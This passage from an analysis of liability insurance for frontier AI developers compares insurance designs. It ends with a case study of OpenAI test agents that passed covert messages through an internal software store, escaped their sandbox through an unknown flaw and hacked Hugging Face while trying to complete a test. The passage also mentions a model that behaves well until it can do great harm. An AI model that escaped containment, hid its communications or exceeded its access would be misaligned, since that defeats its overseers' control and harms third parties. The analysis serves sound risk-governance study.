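| $100 billion | $50 million | Breaks even |
| $131 billion | $65.5 million | Yes |
| The whole $500 billion | $250 million | Yes |

The developer would have to stand to lose about $100 billion before it took the precaution for financial reasons alone. Private insurers cannot provide that much cover. Trout finds that the largest single policies are in the low billions of dollars and that no company has more than about $20 billion of cover in total. All American property and liability insurers together had about $1.1 trillion of capital in 2023, so the catastrophe in the example would use up nearly half of it.

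Some developers may have enough money of their own to make the precaution worthwhile without insurance. Anthropic had the $131 billion shown in the table when it filed to sell shares, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and with these invented odds it would take the precaution uninsured. But it had also committed to spending about $800 billion on computing power, so much of the cash could be gone before a catastrophe happened. The result also depends on the odds. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 0.01%, the same precaution would save Anthropic only $6.5 million a year.

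Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon have even more to lose, with net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars each, and Trout doubts that insurance would do much about judgment-proofness in companies of that size. Trout's case for compulsory cover rests more on other distortions, especially overconfidence and the race for market share. Managers can easily ignore a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, but a large annual premium is hard to ignore.

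### What inspections and conditions could add

Premiums would be high. Insurers told Trout that they might cover a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic AI risk for about 6–10% of the policy limit a year, compared with 0.05–0.5% for typical cyber insurance. At 6–10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, although the expected claims in the example are only $2 million.

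Most of that premium would pay investors for putting $2 billion at risk and compensate the insurer for not knowing the true odds. The precaution would not reduce the capital the insurer has to hold, so it could earn a large discount only by making the insurer more certain of the odds. Suppose an insurer feared that the annual chance of a catastrophe was 5% and so included $100 million in the premium for expected claims. A developer that let in the insurer's engineers and convinced them that the chance was at most 1% could save $80 million. Weil describes such a surcharge as a tax on opacity, which developers could reduce by making their systems easier to evaluate. This could strongly reward openness, but developers would earn the discount for whatever impressed the insurer, whether or not it made the model safer.

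An insurer could also make the $50 million precaution a condition of cover. If the law required insurance and no other insurer would sell it, the developer would have to comply or stop work. This could work where the price fails, because the developer pays for the precaution and the insurer only has to require it.

However, the insurer has little reason of its own to require the precaution, which saves it $1 million a year in expected claims. A rival that offered the same policy without the condition would take on that extra $1 million in expected claims and win a premium of at least $120 million. Competition could therefore remove the condition unless every insurer feared the catastrophe enough to demand it. This example supports having a single insurer, or a law that sets minimum conditions for all insurers.

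### The rival designs

Trout and Weil disagree about competition among insurers. Weil expects it to make them price accurately, while Trout expects a single specialised insurer to spend more on prevention.

Trout contrasts two ways of making insurance compulsory. A broad law might require every company that builds or uses AI to have about $100 million of cover from any insurer. Insurers would compete to sell it, exclude catastrophes if they could, and learn what to charge as claims came in. The largest developers would use captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure. Trout thinks such a law would do little for safety.

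Trout thinks a better law would apply only to the few frontier developers and only to specified catastrophes. Each developer would need about $2 billion or more of cover from an insurer with a high financial rating. The policy could not exclude biological or nuclear weapons, the failure of critical infrastructure or widespread failures of AI agents. A captive insurer owned by one developer would not qualify. Trout would also require the insurer to search for new threats, because insurers have done worst with risks they had not imagined.

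Insurers would probably refuse to sell such a policy, since they told Trout that coverage much above $500 million was likely to be unavailable. Trout therefore suggests that government encourage developers to form a mutual, while threatening to create a joint underwriting association, a pool that insurers must join. The mutual would be cheaper because it returns its surplus to members, and it could borrow engineers from them, as INPO does from nuclear plants. If five developers owned it, each would contribute $400 million to a $2 billion claim, which a company with Anthropic's cash could afford. But the developers would then be risking their own money, so the scheme would work only if they inspected one another strictly.

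Afroze's compulsory pools, modelled on the shipping clubs, would suit frequent, moderate losses, such as those from a hospital's faulty diagnostic tool. Frontier developers are too few to form many pools, and losses from an accident large enough to threaten a developer would soon exceed the $500 million the pools would share.

Weil would have government set minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, without judging which models are safe. Policies would cover the whole developer for a year at a time. A new frontier training run or a decision to release a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) would trigger a new assessment. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones. These rules go further than the FRONTIER Act, which protects independent verification organisations (IVOs) from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes.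 They might also make insurers wary of putting frank opinions in writing.

Gregory Allen of CSIS proposes a federal backstop that Congress would prepare now but activate only once there was better evidence about AI losses. CSIS cites a sketch by 37 authors from insurers, AI developers and research groups, in which private cover would pay roughly the first $500 million, an industry fund would pay up to the low tens of billions, and government would pay above that. The law would have to define which AI failures counted, how large the losses had to be and which official would decide, to avoid a dispute like Merck's over the NotPetya attack.

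| | Who takes part | Private money | Losses above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trout | A few frontier developers | About $2 billion or more each, for named catastrophes | A government scheme could charge premiums for them |
| Weil | Frontier developers | A legal minimum, within what insurers can pay | Developers share them, perhaps with a government backstop |
| Afroze | Companies in each industry that uses AI | Pools share up to $500 million | Reinsurers |
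| CSIS | Insurers and the AI industry | Possibly $500 million, then a fund in the low tens of billions | Federal government |

### Putting more than a policy at stake

None of the private layers in the table reaches $100 billion. Weil offers two ways to get closer.

One option is to make every frontier developer pay a share of the damages from any catastrophe that one of them causes, as reactor owners do under the Price-Anderson Act. Suppose six developers with $20 billion each were all liable. The $50 million precaution would save each of them $10 million a year, including the developer that took it, for a total of $60 million. The other five would therefore have good reason to demand the precaution and even to help pay for it.

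AI developers in a shared scheme would need to see inside one another's laboratories to check what each had done. Electricity companies could open their plants to each other fairly easily in 1979 because most of them served different areas. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely, so an insurer or an inspection body might have to do the checking and keep the details from the other members.

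Weil would also have courts award punitive damages for near misses, set high enough to account for the catastrophe that nearly happened. Suppose a developer has a hundred near misses for every catastrophe, so the yearly chance of a near miss is 10%. With only $20 billion of its own, the developer ignores $480 billion of the possible loss, an expected cost of $480 million a year. Damages of $4.8 billion for each near miss would make it bear that cost. The precaution would also halve the chance of a near miss, saving the developer $240 million a year in expected damages. Added to the original $10 million, that equals the precaution's whole benefit to society.

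A $4.8 billion penalty is also small enough for this developer to pay. But a court would have to estimate how close the near miss came to disaster, and a tenfold error would make the penalty either $480 million or $48 billion. The US Supreme Court suggested in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation for actual harm. If the near miss did $10 million of damage, a court following that guidance might allow less than $100 million. Developers would also have a strong reason to hide near misses, so the penalties would have to be backed by compulsory reporting and severe punishment for concealment.

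### Objections

Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on, and Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that they could tell a safe developer from a dangerous one. Weil replies that insurers need only a price they are willing to stand behind, and that they covered satellite launches and nuclear reactors before either had a history of losses. The nuclear precedent only partly supports this, since the first policies covered a small part of the possible damage. Trout adds that an insurer can require good practices without pricing them exactly, and that government would find frontier AI just as hard to assess. Both replies are reasonable defences of insurers as inspectors, but they give less support to the idea that premiums would measure the risk accurately.

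Under the CSIS plan, a federal agency would start to fill the gap in data by collecting anonymous reports of minor incidents, as American aviation does. Companies would be legally required to report serious ones. This should help insurers price common failures. It would help less with catastrophes, because even a hundred reports of wrongly approved invoices are little help in judging whether someone could use a model to make a weapon.

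Under a negligence rule, a monopoly insurer could also have an interest in low standards. Trout concedes that it might even oppose a developer that wanted to raise the standard, since that could make the insurer's other customers look careless. The insurer would still want every developer to meet the existing standard. Compulsory cover would remove one reason for it to keep risks high, because developers would have to keep buying insurance however safe they became. These points only partly answer the objection, which also applies to a mutual, since the developers that own it would face fewer claims if standards stayed low. Strict liability would address the problem more directly.

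The insurer might also lobby against wider liability. Trout cites a study that found surprisingly little sign that the insurance industry influenced American legal reforms in the 1970s and 1980s. But those insurers had many kinds of customers, and an insurer that covered only a few very rich AI companies could have much more focused aims.

Limits on liability would make cover cheaper but could weaken the incentive to take care. Trout expects a high limit to do little harm, reasoning that developers and insurers would not take much more care once potential damages passed a certain level. The example gives some reason to doubt this. A $20 billion limit would not affect the developer with $20 billion, but for one with $131 billion it would cut the precaution's yearly value from $65.5 million to $10 million, and that developer would no longer take it.

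A federal backstop raises the same problem. In the example, with $500 million of private cover and a $20 billion industry fund, the government would pay about 96% of the loss. CSIS argues that a backstop would cost nothing if no catastrophe occurred, but promising one could make a catastrophe more likely.

Government could charge for the backstop, which Trout supports. A fee equal to the government's expected payment would be about $480 million a year, and halving it for developers that took the precaution would save them $240 million. This would solve the incentive problem without requiring private insurers to hold more capital. But officials would have to estimate the odds. If they put the chance at 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the discount would be only $24 million, and developers would not take the precaution.

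Some critics fear that private rules would displace public ones and leave government without experts of its own. Trout considers this a serious concern that needs fuller study, but points out that private regulators often work harder when they fear government will step in. The two appear able to coexist, since in nuclear power the NRC kept its own inspectors after the industry created INPO. Weil would also keep public oversight of risks too extreme to affect premiums. A government that relied on insurers for everything else might still struggle to recruit people able to oversee those risks.

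No payment could make up for the worst outcomes. Anthropic told investors in its S-1 filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). After a disaster on that scale there might be no working court and no solvent insurer, so the threat of a lawsuit would give a developer no further reason to prevent it. Weil and Trout both reply that preventing smaller accidents would help to prevent the largest, because many of the precautions are the same. That is plausible for security and containment, but less convincing for a model that behaves well until it can do enormous harm, because such a model might cause few of the smaller accidents from which an insurer could learn.

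### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company was testing the hacking abilities of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased research model. The agents worked in a sandbox, an environment meant to have no connection to the internet. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities.

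In May, agents started passing messages to one another through Artifactory, a software store on OpenAI's internal network. In early July they compromised the store and caused an outage. Agents then used a previously unknown flaw in the store to escape the sandbox and reach the internet, where they broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI concluded that they were trying to solve the test. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert, who agreed that the agent had not "gone rogue" and said that it had, in effect, cheated at its assigned task.

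OpenAI disclosed its part in the hack on 21 July, according to Reuters' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* (2026). The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

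Several parties could have claimed compensation. Hugging Face presumably had to investigate the attack and repair its systems. Agents had also hijacked its users' accounts as early as May, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026). The agents also got into a customer's account on Modal, which rents out computing power, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Each victim would have to prove its losses, which for many users may have been very small.

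A nonprofit and California's attorney general brought the two best-known lawsuits. The nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI on 29 September, arguing that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It relies on California's computer crime law and on the rule that a company cannot blame its AI, and it wants the court to prevent further hacking (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI calls the case completely without merit. The attorney general sued in November and also accused OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigations (CyberScoop, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

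A liability insurer might pay very little in either case. The attorney general is asking for civil penalties and court orders, which liability policies usually do not cover. The nonprofit is suing under the computer crime law, which applies to someone who "knowingly" gains access without permission, and Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of knowing that its agents were out of control. California does not let insurers pay for harm that a policyholder causes wilfully, so stronger evidence that OpenAI knew would make it easier for an insurer to refuse to pay.

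An insurer that expected to pay little for the breach would have had little reason to prevent it. Weil's proposal for near misses would have made the possible penalty much larger, but OpenAI itself would have had to pay it, because California bars insurers from paying punitive damages. An insurer with $2 billion at risk under Trout's scheme would have had a different reason to prevent the breach, because a model that can escape a sandbox to cheat on a test might also escape and damage a power grid.

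Such an insurer could have asked for several precautions before the tests began.

| What happened | What an insurer might have required | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Agents passed messages through Artifactory in May | Report unexpected behaviour and pause similar tests until an engineer approves the fix | Probably the best chance of preventing the attack |
| A flaw in Artifactory gave agents a way out | A second barrier that does not depend on the first | Might have stopped the agents even though nobody knew of the flaw |
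| OpenAI had turned off some safeguards | A separate monitor that stays on during tests | OpenAI found that the safeguards in its products would have flagged the attack as unsafe |
| The attack went on for more than two days | An automatic shutdown if an agent reaches the internet | Would probably have shortened it |

OpenAI has since announced similar measures, including stronger isolation, regular security tests, closer monitoring and a central incident team. These are fairly standard security practices, so an insurer would not have had to invent them. But it would have had to know in May that agents were using Artifactory to communicate, and it would not have learned this from a yearly questionnaire. The policy would have had to require prompt reports from inside the laboratory, and the insurer would have needed engineers who understood why the messages mattered.

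Those engineers would also have had to avoid asking for too much. The simplest way to prevent the attack would have been to forbid tests with safeguards turned off, but then OpenAI and its insurer would have known less about what the models could do.
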